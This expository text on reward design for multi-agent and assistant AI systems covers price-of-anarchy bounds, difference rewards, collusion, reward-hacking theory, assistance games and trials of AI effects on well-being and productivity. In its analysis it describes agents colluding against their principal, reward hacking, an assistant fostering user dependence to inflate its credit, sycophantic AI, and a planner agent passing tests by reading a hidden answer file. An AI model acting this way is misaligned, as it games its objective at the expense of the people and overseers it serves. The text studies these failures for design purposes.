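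### When an equilibrium is at least half as good as the best outcome

The price of anarchy measures how bad an equilibrium can be. It is the highest possible G divided by G at the worst equilibrium. In 2002, Vetta proved that it is at most 2 for a class of problems called valid utility games. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (2024) lists three conditions for this class:

- G has diminishing returns, so an agent adds no more to a larger group than to a smaller one.
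- Each agent's reward is at least its marginal contribution, which is its difference reward.
- The agents' rewards add up to no more than G.

The bound also requires that additional actions never lower G, as *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) makes clear.

To see why the bound holds for difference rewards, let a be the joint action at an equilibrium and a* the best joint action. Write b_i for what the agents other than i do at the equilibrium. Then

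G(a*) ≤ G(a and a* together) ≤ G(a) + Σ [G(a*_i, b_i) − G(b_i)] ≤ G(a) + Σ g_i(a) ≤ 2G(a)

The first step holds because additional actions never lower G. The second uses diminishing returns, since each agent's best action adds no more on top of everything else than it would to b_i alone. The third holds because no agent can earn more by switching from its equilibrium action. The last holds because the rewards sum to at most G.

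The rovers stuck at 101 out of 199 meet all these conditions, so agents can come very close to the limit. The site that needs three rovers together does not have diminishing returns. It has an equilibrium where G is 0, although 12 is possible.

The guarantee also covers some rewards that are not factored. For example, rewards meet its conditions when two rovers at the same site split the site's value equally. In the original two-rover problem, both rovers then go to X and earn 5 each, so the principal gets 10 out of 13. Team rewards add up to more than G, but the bound still applies to them because they have the same equilibria as difference rewards, as Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2019) point out in *When Smoothness is Not Enough*.

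Anagnostides and colleagues extend the guarantee to agents with private costs and a principal with a fixed budget, B. If the group S takes part and creates value v(S), agent i receives

B × [v(S) − v(S without i)] / v(S)

Let λ be the largest individual cost as a share of the budget. The best value the principal can afford is at most (2 − λ)/(1 − λ) times the value at any equilibrium, or 2.11 times if no cost exceeds a tenth of the budget. For small λ, the bound stays close to 2 even when all the agents learn at once and never settle, as long as each does about as well on average as its best fixed action would have done. No deterministic payment rule that does not depend on the agents' costs can guarantee a ratio below 2. But if extra participants can lower the value, a broad class of natural payment rules gives no guarantee.

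### When a different reward has better equilibria

Difference rewards can do worse than selfish rewards on this measure. Chandan and colleagues study traffic in which each driver picks a route and the objective is to minimise total delay. Marginal-cost tolls charge each driver for the delay they cause others. A driver's own delay plus the toll then equals their effect on total delay, so the tolls turn selfish costs into difference rewards. The table shows the total delay at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total delay.

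| How delay on a road grows with traffic | No tolls | Marginal-cost tolls | Best tolls based on each road alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearly | 2.50 | 3.00 | 2.01 |
| Quadratically | 9.58 | 13.00 | 5.10 |
| Cubically | 41.54 | 57.36 | 15.55 |

Marginal-cost tolls lead to the best outcome, a ratio of 1, when each driver is a negligible part of the traffic. With a limited number of drivers, the tolls guarantee that the best outcome is an equilibrium, but they can also make much worse outcomes equilibria. The ratios are for the worst possible road networks, so they don't predict delays in a typical one.

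All factored rewards have the same equilibria, so improving the worst equilibrium requires a reward that is not factored. In 100,000 randomly generated problems with diminishing returns, Chandan and colleagues found that the best such reward lowered the price of anarchy by a factor of about 1.14 on average compared with the team reward. But under a reward that is not factored, the best outcome may no longer be an equilibrium.

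### Agents that gain by moving together

Suppose either of two agents can get the principal 10 by taking action A, and the total is still 10 if both take it. Action B yields 6, but only if both agents take it. The default is to do nothing.

| Joint action | G | Agent 1's difference reward | Agent 2's difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A, A) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| (A, B) | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| (B, A) | 10 | 0 | 10 |
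| (B, B) | 6 | 6 | 6 |

At (A, A), both agents earn 0 because each is redundant if the other stays. If they move to B together, both earn 6, while G falls from 10 to 6. Neither agent can change its own counterfactual term, but each can change the other's. By leaving A, each agent lowers the other's counterfactual term from 10 to 0, which outweighs the 4-point drop in G.

The arrangement is unstable if the agents meet only once, because either can raise its reward from 6 to 10 by returning to A. Agents that meet repeatedly can sustain it. Suppose each takes B until the other takes A, and takes A from then on. Keeping to the arrangement gives an agent a discounted total of 6/(1 − γ), while breaking it gives 10 once and nothing afterwards. Keeping to it therefore gives at least as much reward if γ is at least 0.4. The per-round reward is no longer factored over the whole sequence, because an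 agent's choice now affects what the other does later. Clamping the other agent's later choices as part of the effect set would remove the incentive to cooperate in ways that hurt the principal.

If the designer knows which agents might collude, it can treat them as one agent and subtract what G would be without any of them. The pair would then earn 10 at (A, A) and 6 at (B, B). But ten agents can form 1,013 groups of two or more. When all the agents change at once, no others are left to hold fixed, so it follows from Wolpert's description of factored rewards that a reward factored for every group must be an increasing function of G alone. That is in effect the team reward, which keeps all the noise that the difference reward was designed to remove.

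### The same weakness in auctions

Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments, which charge each bidder for the loss it causes the others, have a similar weakness. Ausubel and Milgrom's *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* gives an example with two radio licences for sale. Bidder 1 will pay $2 billion for the pair and nothing for one alone. Bidders 2 and 3 each value a single licence at $0.5 billion. If everyone bids honestly, bidder 1 wins both.

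If bidders 2 and 3 each bid $2 billion for one licence, they both win and pay nothing. Without bidder 2, the others' winning bids would total $2 billion, the same as bidder 3's winning bid when bidder 2 takes part. Bidder 2 therefore appears to cause the others no loss and pays nothing, and the same is true of bidder 3. Each gains $0.5 billion, while the true value of the outcome falls from $2 billion to $1 billion.

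Neither would do this alone. If only bidder 2 exaggerated, bidders 2 and 3 would still win, but bidder 2 would pay $1.5 billion for a licence worth $0.5 billion. As with the two agents that move to B, each colluder depends on the other to change the amount subtracted.

Ausubel and Milgrom show that losing bidders cannot profit this way if the goods are substitutes for every bidder, meaning that a higher price for one good never reduces demand for another. For example, if bidder 1 would pay $1 billion for each licence separately, bidders 2 and 3 would each have to pay $1 billion after exaggerating, which is more than a licence is worth to them.

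Diminishing returns are not enough to prevent collusion under difference rewards. Suppose two rovers can each take either a wide photograph of all ten rocks at a site or a close-up of three of them, and the close-ups don't overlap. G is the number of different rocks photographed, so it has diminishing returns. If both take the wide photograph, G is 10 and both difference rewards are 0. Neither rover can gain by switching alone. If both switch to close-ups, each earns 3 but G falls to 6. The rovers choose the outcome themselves, whereas in an auction the auctioneer works out the best allocation from the bids.

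### Requiring that whatever helps every agent helps the principal

A designer could try to rule out collusion directly by requiring that any change that raises every agent's reward also raises G. The difference reward fails this test when the agents move from (A, A) to (B, B), but giving each agent an equal share of G passes it.

Equal shares nevertheless did badly in the bar simulations by Wolpert and colleagues. A smaller example shows how the damage builds up. Suppose nine rovers can send data through one relay. If k of them use it, each delivers data worth 10 − k, so G is k(10 − k). G is highest, at 25, when five rovers use the relay.

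If each rover's reward is the value of its own data, a sixth rover gains 4 by joining. The other five lose 1 each, and G falls to 24. The requirement does not rule this out, because it applies only to changes that benefit everyone. The remaining rovers join for the same reason until all nine are using the relay and G is 9. Economists call this a tragedy of the commons, because each rover now earns 1, when taking turns in groups of five would have earned them an average of about 2.8 each.

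The kth rover to join receives a difference reward of 11 − 2k. This is 1 for the fifth rover and −1 for the sixth, so the sixth stays out.

A designer can satisfy both requirements by giving the team reward to one agent and difference rewards to the rest. Every reward is then factored, and no change can benefit all the agents without raising G, because one agent's reward is G itself. But any two of the others can still collude, since the requirement on joint changes doesn't cover those that leave even one agent worse off.

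Testing small groups directly is more useful. Before training, the designer can sample joint changes by pairs of agents and record how often both rewards rise while G falls, and by how much. Thirty rovers form only 435 pairs, so the designer can check them all, though this would miss collusion that needs three or more rovers.

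## Using human welfare as the objective

In the examples so far, the designer could write G as a formula, such as the total value of the sites that rovers observe. When agents work for people, the principal usually cares about how well those people's lives go. Nobody has a formula for that, so the designer has to write or learn a proxy objective. A reward that is perfectly factored with respect to the proxy may still lead agents to harm people.

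Human welfare also brings two problems that rover sites don't. People want different things, so a gain for one person may be a loss for another. An agent can also change the people it serves. This includes changing how well they would manage without it, which is what a difference reward subtracts.

### When a proxy is safe to improve

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when an agent could raise a proxy reward while lowering the true reward. They call the two rewards hackable if some change of policy raises the expected total of one and lowers that of the other, and unhackable otherwise.

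In the paper's example, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The table shows four pairs of rewards, with the values for the rooms in that order.

| True values | Proxy | Unhackable? | Change that raises the proxy and lowers the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | Yes | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | No | Clean the attic instead of the other two rooms |
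| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | No | Clean the attic and bedroom instead of the kitchen |

In the first row, the designer has left the kitchen out of the proxy. This is safe because the robot can raise the proxy only by cleaning more of the other two rooms. Even if it also stops cleaning the kitchen, it loses no more true reward there than it gains in the other rooms. In the second row, the robot can stop cleaning two rooms and clean the third instead, which raises the proxy from 0 to 1 but lowers the true reward from 2 to 1.

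The last two rows show that whether it is safe to ignore differences in value also depends on how large they are. It is safe when the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, because any two rooms are worth more than one, but unsafe when the kitchen is worth 3, because it is then worth more than the other two rooms together.

### Why randomness rules out almost every proxy

The safe proxies in the table are safe only if the robot must choose between definitely cleaning a room and definitely not cleaning it. Suppose it can instead clean each room with some probability, and currently cleans each half the time. It then raises its probability of cleaning the attic by 0.1 and lowers its probability of cleaning the kitchen by 0.2. This change raises the value under the proxy 1, 1, 0 by 0.1 but lowers the true value by 0.1.

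Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every finite environment. Over the set of all stochastic policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same value, or the two are equivalent, meaning that they rank all policies in the same order.

The reason is that a policy's value is linear in what the agent does:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a)

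Here R(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, and F(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times policy π takes that action in that state. An agent that can randomise can adjust these counts slightly in every feasible direction.

Treat the true reward and the proxy as two arrows, u and v, in the space of possible adjustments, and scale both to length 1. Now adjust the visit counts a little in the direction v − u. The proxy changes in proportion to

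v · (v − u) = 1 − u · v

and the true reward changes in proportion to

u · (v − u) = u · v − 1

If the arrows point in different directions, u · v is less than 1, so the proxy rises and the true reward falls. Avoiding this requires both arrows to point the same way, which means the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. The argument does not apply to a trivial reward because it has no arrow.

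Skalse and colleagues show that the problem remains even if we consider only policies that already do well on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, because both sets still allow small adjustments in every direction.

Some safe proxies still exist when the set of policies is finite. As long as at least two of the policies have different visit counts, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. The designer can find one by gradually altering the true reward until two policies it ranked differently become tied, before any ranking reverses. A finite environment has finitely many deterministic policies, which is why the cleaning robot had safe proxies before it could randomise.

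There may be few such rewards. In an environment with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies, any reward that gave three of the policies the same value also gave it to the fourth.

Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" because a pair counts as hackable even if the loss is tiny, or if training would never find the only harmful change. They suggest ignoring losses below some threshold, or weighting each change by how likely the agent is to make it. The theorem therefore shows that almost no proxy comes with a guarantee, but experiments are needed to measure how much harm a given proxy does in training.

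### How this differs from being factored

The factored condition applies to single outcomes when one agent changes its action and the others' choices stay fixed, whatever those choices are. Unhackability applies to the average rewards of every pair of policies in a chosen set, which may include joint changes by several agents. It also allows one reward to stay the same while the other changes, which the factored condition does not.

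A reward can therefore meet one condition and fail the other. In the table, G is the true objective and is never negative. The entries hold in general, but problems with very few outcomes can be exceptions.

| Agent reward | Factored? | Unhackable when one agent changes its policy? | Unhackable when all agents change together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team reward | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Difference reward | Yes | Yes | No |
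| G squared | Yes | No | No |
| The same reward for everything | No | Yes | Yes |

G squared fails because it favours gambles, such as the rover's risky route. The difference reward fails in the last column because two agents can lower each other's counterfactual terms, as when both moved from action A to action B in the earlier example. A constant reward is safe, but the agent learns nothing from it.

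When one agent can randomise and the others' policies are fixed, the theorem requires the average of any nontrivial reward to equal the average of G multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. The designer can subtract a term that the agent cannot affect, but cannot rescale G nonlinearly.

A difference reward protects the principal only if G is what the principal wants. If G is a proxy for welfare, the reward has every flaw that G has.

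Since nobody can write down true welfare, a designer can instead check a proxy against people's judgements. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, ask a person to compare pairs of outcomes, or of gambles over outcomes, and count how often the reward ranks them the same way. Their score is

(P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

where P is the number of pairs on which the two agree, Q is the number they rank in opposite orders, X is the number tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person. If a person ranks ten pairs, and the reward agrees on seven, reverses two and ties one, the score is 5/√90, or 0.53. A score of 1 means complete agreement.

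The reward should match people's preferences over gambles as well as over guaranteed outcomes. Suppose a self-driving car's reward is 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. These values rank the three outcomes sensibly. But a policy that crashes on one trip in ten earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, which is more than staying parked earns, even though most people would rather the car stayed parked.

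In a study, 11 practitioners chose rewards that produced good policies 41% more often when they had access to the score. Like the degree of factoredness, the score depends on which comparisons the designer includes, so it can miss a rare disaster.

### Paying the agent in the person's own reward

If almost every proxy is hackable, a designer might prefer to use the person's actual reward without writing it down. This is the idea behind assistance games, also known as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) starts from a version in which a robot acts on behalf of a person but is initially uncertain about that person's payoffs. Both receive the person's reward, which the robot has to infer from the person's behaviour.

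This is in effect a team reward shared by one person and one robot. The robot cannot gain at the person's expense because it has no separate reward. Its uncertainty also gives it a reason to ask before acting.

For example, suppose a household robot believes there is a 60% chance that tidying its owner's desk is worth 3 to the owner, and a 40% chance that it is worth −4 because the papers are in a deliberate order. Tidying without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 4 = 0.2. If the annoyance of being asked reduces the owner's welfare by 0.5, asking first has an expected value of 0.6 × 3 − 0.5 = 1.3, so the robot asks. If it were 95% sure that the owner wanted a tidy desk, it would expect 2.65 from tidying at once and 2.35 from asking, so it would tidy without asking.

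These are expected values under the robot's own beliefs. If it misreads the owner, perhaps by mistaking a bad habit for a preference, it is maximising a proxy again and the theorem applies to that proxy. A robot that is confidently wrong also has no reason to ask the owner.

As Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, prove under stated assumptions, an agent's gain from acting autonomously cannot lower the human's value.

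### When people want different things

An assistance game with one person has a definite objective, but with two people there may be no reward that serves both. Suppose an action raises one person's welfare by 3 and lowers another's by 1. If the agent's reward rises when it takes the action, the reward is not factored with the second person's welfare. If the reward falls, it is not factored with the first person's. If the reward stays the same, it does not by itself harm either person's interests, but it gives the agent no guidance about the action.

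The designer must therefore choose an aggregate, a rule for combining everyone's welfare into one objective. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) mentions two common choices: the sum of everyone's rewards and the reward of whoever is worst off. The table applies both to the action above, from two different starting points.

| Welfare before (first person, second person) | Welfare after | Change in sum | Change in minimum |
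|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4 | 8, 3 | +2 | −1 |
| 2, 6 | 5, 5 | +2 | +3 |

The sum favours the action in both cases. The minimum favours it only when the first person starts out worse off.

The sum also depends on how the designer measures each person's welfare. If a different questionnaire multiplied the second person's scores by four, the loss would count as 4 and the sum would fall by 1. The designer cannot use the mathematics of reward design to decide which scale is right.

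Once the designer has chosen an aggregate, all the earlier methods apply to it. A difference reward built from the sum is factored with respect to the sum, but it doesn't protect individuals. An agent could impose the same small loss on the second person every day, as long as the first person gained more each time. Compensation can sometimes solve this. If the first person gives the second person 2 whenever the agent takes the action, each of them gains 1, and a reward that favours the action is in this case factored with respect to both people's welfare.

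### Getting people to say what they want

To calculate an aggregate, the designer has to know each person's gains and losses. People who know that an agent will act on their answers have a reason to exaggerate. If the agent maximises the sum, the second person can block the action by reporting a loss of 4 instead of 1.

Groves payments remove this incentive. Each person receives a payment equal to the total value that everyone else reports for the chosen outcome, minus a term that depends only on the others' reports. A person's own value plus this payment has the same form as a difference reward, so they do best by reporting honestly, whatever the others report.

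Suppose the designer uses the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves version. If both people are honest, the agent takes the action. The first person pays 1, the loss the action causes the second person, and is left with a gain of 2. The second person pays nothing and loses 1. If the second person instead reports a loss of 4, the agent doesn't act, and the first person misses a gain of 3. The second person must then pay 3, which is worse than losing 1.

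The scheme finds the action with the highest sum but doesn't compensate the loser. If the designer passed the first person's payment on to the second, the second could earn more by claiming a larger loss. People who lie together can also profit, as the bidders for radio licences did.

A more basic limit is that the payments require money, and a unit of money must be worth the same to everyone. Suppose the second person is rich, and a unit of money matters a tenth as much to them. They would honestly report that avoiding the action is worth 10 units of money, and they would be willing to pay 3 to block it. The payments would then maximise total willingness to pay rather than total welfare. Fickinger and Critch's group do not pursue this approach because no money changes hands between the AI system and its users in the situations they study.

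Without payments, the options are poor. By Gibbard's theorem, if everyone always has a best report whatever the others do, the procedure either has only two possible outcomes, lets one person choose alone, or uses a lottery to pick between procedures of these kinds.

Fickinger and colleagues apply this to robots that learn from demonstrations. In a multi-principal assistance game, several people show a robot what they want, and the robot tries to maximise the sum of their rewards. Each person cares only about their own reward, so the game is no longer fully cooperative.

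One standard method matches the average of what the people demonstrate. Suppose a robot will divide its time between cooking and cleaning. The first person wants it to spend 50% of its time cooking, and the second wants 70%. If both demonstrate honestly, the robot settles on 60%. The second person can do better by demonstrating

2 × 70 − 50 = 90%

which brings the average to 70%. If the first person responds in the same way, they end up demonstrating 0% and 100%, and the robot spends half its time cooking. It has then learned almost nothing about what either of them wants. Fickinger and colleagues show that a person can find the best misleading demonstration quickly even in more complicated tasks, so the difficulty of the calculation is no protection.

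They propose using demonstrations that have real consequences for the person who gives them. Someone who shows a robot how to run a household by cooking for a week also has to eat the food. Each person then tries to maximise

β × (reward from their own demonstration) + (reward from what the robot does)

where β is the importance of the demonstration compared with the robot's later work. Suppose each demonstration is a single choice, and rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M. A dishonest choice costs at least β, and the most it can gain through the robot is M. If β is greater than M, honesty is always best.

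This is a demanding condition. If rewards run from 0 to 10, the demonstration has to matter more than ten times as much as everything the robot does afterwards. A robot that works for years after a week of demonstrations falls far short of this. Smaller values of β still help. In a vote between three options by three people, raising β from 0 to 1 reduces the share of possible preferences that allow manipulation from 1/3 to 1/9.

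### When the agent changes the people it serves

An agent that works with people can often change its own counterfactual term.

Suppose an assistant raises a team's output from 8 to 10, so its difference reward is 2. Now suppose it makes the team dependent on it, perhaps by doing all the work that used to keep people's skills up. Output is then 9 with the assistant and would be 3 without it. The assistant's reward rises to 6, although the team is worse off.

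| | Plain help | Help that creates dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Output with the assistant | 10 | 9 |
| Output if the assistant is switched off today | 8 | 3 |
| Output if the team had never had the assistant | 8 | 8 |
| Reward, subtracting the output if switched off today | 2 | 6 |
| Reward, subtracting the output if never introduced | 2 | 1 |

The reward fails because the assistant's earlier actions change the counterfactual term. The designer can prevent this by subtracting the output the team would have produced if it had never had the assistant. People's skills are in the assistant's effect set, so the counterfactual term must not depend on how the assistant has changed those skills.

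The right counterfactual is hard to compute. After two years without the assistant, the team might have learned new skills, hired someone or bought another tool. The designer can't replay those two years, and a simulation would need an accurate model of how people learn and organise their work. The team's output before the assistant arrived is a simple substitute. It keeps the reward factored because the assistant can't change the past, but everything else that affects output over the two years adds noise.

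The two counterfactuals differ in practice. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some people an AI assistant for eleven fraction problems, then removed it without warning. These people solved 71% of the next three problems, while people who had never had the assistant solved 77%. A reward that used 71% as the baseline instead of 77% would overstate the assistant's contribution by 6 percentage points.

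This was their second experiment. The first found a larger gap, 57% against 74%, but its rule for excluding weak participants was less effective when those participants could get correct answers from the AI. The second experiment largely fixed this by testing participants before the AI was available. Among people with the assistant, those who mostly asked it for answers later solved 65% of the problems, and those who asked for hints solved 76%. People chose how to use it, so this comparison doesn't prove that asking for answers caused the difference. The experiment took about 15 minutes, so it provides little evidence about what happens over years.

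Dependence can also affect people's relationships. In the three-week study *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), users of a flattering AI became nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. They also reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions. An AI that makes people's alternatives worse will look more useful if its benefit is wrongly measured against those worsened alternatives. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) also found that five days of advice from an AI could change how willing people said they were to seek advice from other people.

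### When the agent changes what people want

An agent can change a person's preferences as well as their skills, so the designer must decide which preferences count. Suppose an assistant persuades someone to give up a hobby, and the person would have rated giving it up as a loss of 3 beforehand but rates it as a gain of 3 afterwards. An agent rewarded according to the later preferences can increase its reward by changing them, but one rewarded according to the original preferences may obstruct changes the person would welcome, such as learning to enjoy a new kind of music.

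*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight definitions of alignment that allow for changes in people's preferences. All eight either risk encouraging unwanted AI influence on people or are too cautious, which suggests there may be no simple solution.

Another approach is to remove the agent's reason to influence people. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) uses the term "delicate state" for things that are easy to manipulate and hard to specify a good outcome for, such as a person's political beliefs. The designer computes the reward so that the agent gains nothing by controlling the delicate state. In the dependence example, this could mean scoring the assistant as if the team's skills had developed without it.

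The assistant then has no incentive either to create dependence or to avoid it. If giving people answers weakens their skills, the reward does not fall. The approach is safe only if the delicate state is stable enough to withstand unintended influence. Subtracting the output of a team that never had the assistant does penalise the damage, because the lost skill lowers actual output without changing the subtracted term.

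### Trials as estimates of a difference reward

A randomised trial offers a way to estimate the counterfactual without modelling it. The experimenter gives the assistant to a random half of the participants and measures everyone's outcomes. The estimate is

(average outcome with the assistant) − (average outcome without it)

The control group shows what would have happened to similar people without the assistant. Because access to it is assigned at random, the expected difference in average welfare between the two groups equals the average difference reward, provided that the assistant doesn't affect the control group and people don't drop out selectively.

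Trials are too slow to provide a reward for every action, so they are better suited to checking a finished design than to training. If outcomes have a standard deviation of σ and each group has n people, the estimated effect has a standard error of σ√(2/n). Measuring an effect of 0.1σ with a standard error of 0.05σ therefore requires 800 people in each group.

The control group's treatment is the default action, and the choice of default matters as much as it did for the rovers. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) acknowledges that its 28-day trial lacked a group that used no chatbot. The trial can compare versions of ChatGPT with one another, but it cannot estimate the effect of using ChatGPT rather than no chatbot.

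### What trials of well-being found

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Most had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships, while the control group talked to it about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a personal issue reported following the advice.

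On a five-point scale of how much the advice made them feel better, people who had followed it gave ratings about one point higher than people who had not. The same gap appeared in the control group, where the advice was about hobbies, so the gap alone doesn't show that the advice worked.

The researchers also combined ten questionnaires into a measure of well-being. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed personal issues scored 0.09 lower than the control group, who had chatted about hobbies. At the follow-up, the difference was −0.02 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.04), so personal advice had no measurable lasting benefit over a chat about hobbies. Since both groups used the AI, the trial doesn't show whether either conversation was better than none.

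In a longer trial with a similar result, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 people talk to an AI every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make it either seek or avoid a personal relationship with the user. At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but the gap fell to 4 points by the twentieth session. These versions also increased people's sadness at the end of conversations and their intention to seek AI companionship in future, but had no discernible effect on emotional or social health.

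About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. A reward based on how often people return would count this as success. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers typically train models on preferences from single interactions, where the relationship-seeking versions looked best.

Other systems may do better. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI designed for psychological support with group therapy and a waiting list among 977 university students. After 12 weeks, and again three months later, the AI group had larger gains in well-being and life satisfaction than either other group. Being on a waiting list is closer to having no AI than chatting about hobbies is, although people who know they are waiting for help may report feeling worse because of it.

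### What trials of productivity found

In a trial of early-2025 AI programming tools, developers on average thought the tools had sped them up when they had actually slowed them down. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, asked 16 experienced developers to complete 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly assigned whether AI was allowed for each task.

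| | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the trial | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

An agent rewarded for perceived usefulness would have earned a high reward for slowing its users down.

The tools have since improved. In February 2026, METR (2026), which ran the first trial, published results from a second one that began in August 2025. AI reduced the time per task by 18% for ten developers from the original group (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for 47 new developers (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

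METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks in case those tasks were randomly assigned to the group without AI. Lower pay than in the first trial may have contributed.

A simple calculation shows how this distorts the result. Suppose AI saves 60% of the time on half of all tasks and nothing on the other half, so the true average is 30%. If developers hold back 40% of the tasks on which AI helps, the trial finds an average saving of

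(0.6 × 60%) / 1.6 = 22.5%

Time is also an imperfect measure of value, because some developers chose different kinds of tasks when they had AI, and some produced work of a different quality.

By May 2026, METR (2026) was also using surveys that asked people how much AI had increased their speed and the value of their work. It calls surveys "a flawed but useful complement" to other evidence, mainly because people have trouble answering such questions accurately. In the first trial, the developers' estimate was 39 percentage points away from the measurement, which suggests how large the errors can be.

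Both METR trials compared tasks the same developers did with and without AI. For a developer who has used AI every day for a year, the tasks without it show the effect of losing AI today, not how they would have worked had they never used it. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. If regular use has weakened developers' skills, such a trial counts the loss as a benefit of AI, just as the assistant earned 6 by creating dependence. Assigning AI by developer instead of by task, before developers come to rely on it, would give a better estimate. METR has considered assigning it by developer, but expects that even more people would then refuse to take part.

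## Testing the design against a wrong objective

A difference reward is factored with respect to whatever function the designer wrote down. If that function is a proxy that omits something the principal cares about, agents still learn to raise the proxy, and the difference reward corrects none of the error.

Suppose each visit to site Y does 5 units of damage, perhaps by contaminating the soil, and the proxy leaves that damage out. In the table, Ĝ is the proxy and G is the true objective.

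| Joint action | Ĝ | G | Rover 1's difference reward from Ĝ | Rover 1's difference reward from G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (X, X) | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| (X, Y) | 13 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| (Y, X) | 13 | 8 | 3 | −2 |
| (Y, Y) | 3 | −7 | 0 | −5 |

If rover 1 moves from X to Y while rover 2 stays at X, rover 1's reward rises by 3 and the principal loses 2. Rovers that learn from this reward settle at different sites, which is worth 8 to the principal, compared with 10 if both stayed at X. The local reward happens to do better here because it would send both rovers to X.

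Choosing another default action doesn't help. An error in the subtracted term cancels when an agent compares two actions, but an error in Ĝ itself does not. Let e be the error, Ĝ − G. When one agent changes its action,

change in reward = change in Ĝ = change in G + change in e

If the change in e is smaller in size than the change in G, the reward and the true objective move in the same direction, so the move is safe. At (X, X), the error changes by 5 and G by only −2, so the reward rises even though G falls. When rover 2 is at Y, a move from X to Y by rover 1 also changes the error by 5, but it lowers G by 15, so the reward still falls and rover 1 stays at X.

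When the proxy omits some of the damage a move causes, a move that raises the proxy hurts the principal if the omitted damage exceeds the gain in the proxy.

### Why a more learnable reward can do more harm

The team reward contains the same wrong incentive, because Ĝ also rises by 3 when rover 1 moves to Y. The two rewards differ in how quickly the rover learns that this move increases its reward.

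The distant third rover's finds are worth anything from 0 to 50. If all values in that range are equally likely, they add a variance of 208 to rover 1's team reward. If rover 2 stays at X, rover 1 must try each site about 185 times before the 3-point gap is twice its standard error. Under the difference reward, the third rover's finds cancel out, so one try of each site is enough.

Noise therefore delays the damage, and a designer may notice the problem in the meantime. But it is poor protection, because after only ten tries of each site, a rover with the team reward would already prefer Y about two times in three. The noise also delays every useful lesson as much as the harmful one.

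In teams of language models, assigning credit more precisely would also reinforce behavior that a wrong objective rewards. Suppose a planner tells a programmer to look up the answer in a file that should have been hidden, and this raises the chance of passing the tests from 50% to 100%. A method that replays the run with other messages would correctly attribute the higher score to this message and reward the planner for it.

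*WorkForceAgent-R1* (2025), an experiment with web agents, shows how fast this can happen. It compared a sparse reward, which gave credit only for correct formats and actions, with denser rewards that gave partial credit for text resembling the right action. With the densest reward, the average score quickly rose to nearly 0.6, but then the model began to repeat the most common click command from its prompts, and its responses shrank to almost nothing. With a partly dense reward, the model kept generating actions after it should have stopped. However, the dense rewards were also worse proxies, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of learnability.

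Making a reward easier to learn from can also introduce new errors. *CAPO* (2025) argues that methods that use an auxiliary model to assign detailed credit inherently allow the agent to exploit that model. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) similarly argues that every component added by shaping gives the agent something new to exploit. Potential-based shaping is an exception because its bonuses cancel by the end of the task.

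### What a bounded error guarantees

Almost no proxy is unhackable, but a designer who knows how wrong the proxy can be can still limit the damage. Suppose Ĝ differs from G by at most k at every step, whatever the state and the agents' actions. Let J(π) be the expected discounted total of G under the agents' joint policy π, and Ĵ(π) the same total for Ĝ. The gap between them is at most

k + γk + γ²k + … = k/(1 − γ)

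Now suppose the agents move from an old policy to a new one with at least as high a proxy total. Then

J(new) ≥ Ĵ(new) − k/(1 − γ) ≥ Ĵ(old) − k/(1 − γ) ≥ J(old) − 2k/(1 − γ)

The first and last steps use the limit on the gap, and the middle step uses the proxy improvement. The principal therefore loses at most 2k/(1 − γ).

With k = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the limit on the principal's loss is 2, while a steady reward of 1 per step totals 100. The loss can reach this limit. If the old policy earns 1 per step and the new one earns 0.98, but the proxy scores both at 0.99, the principal's total falls from 100 to 98 with no change in the proxy.

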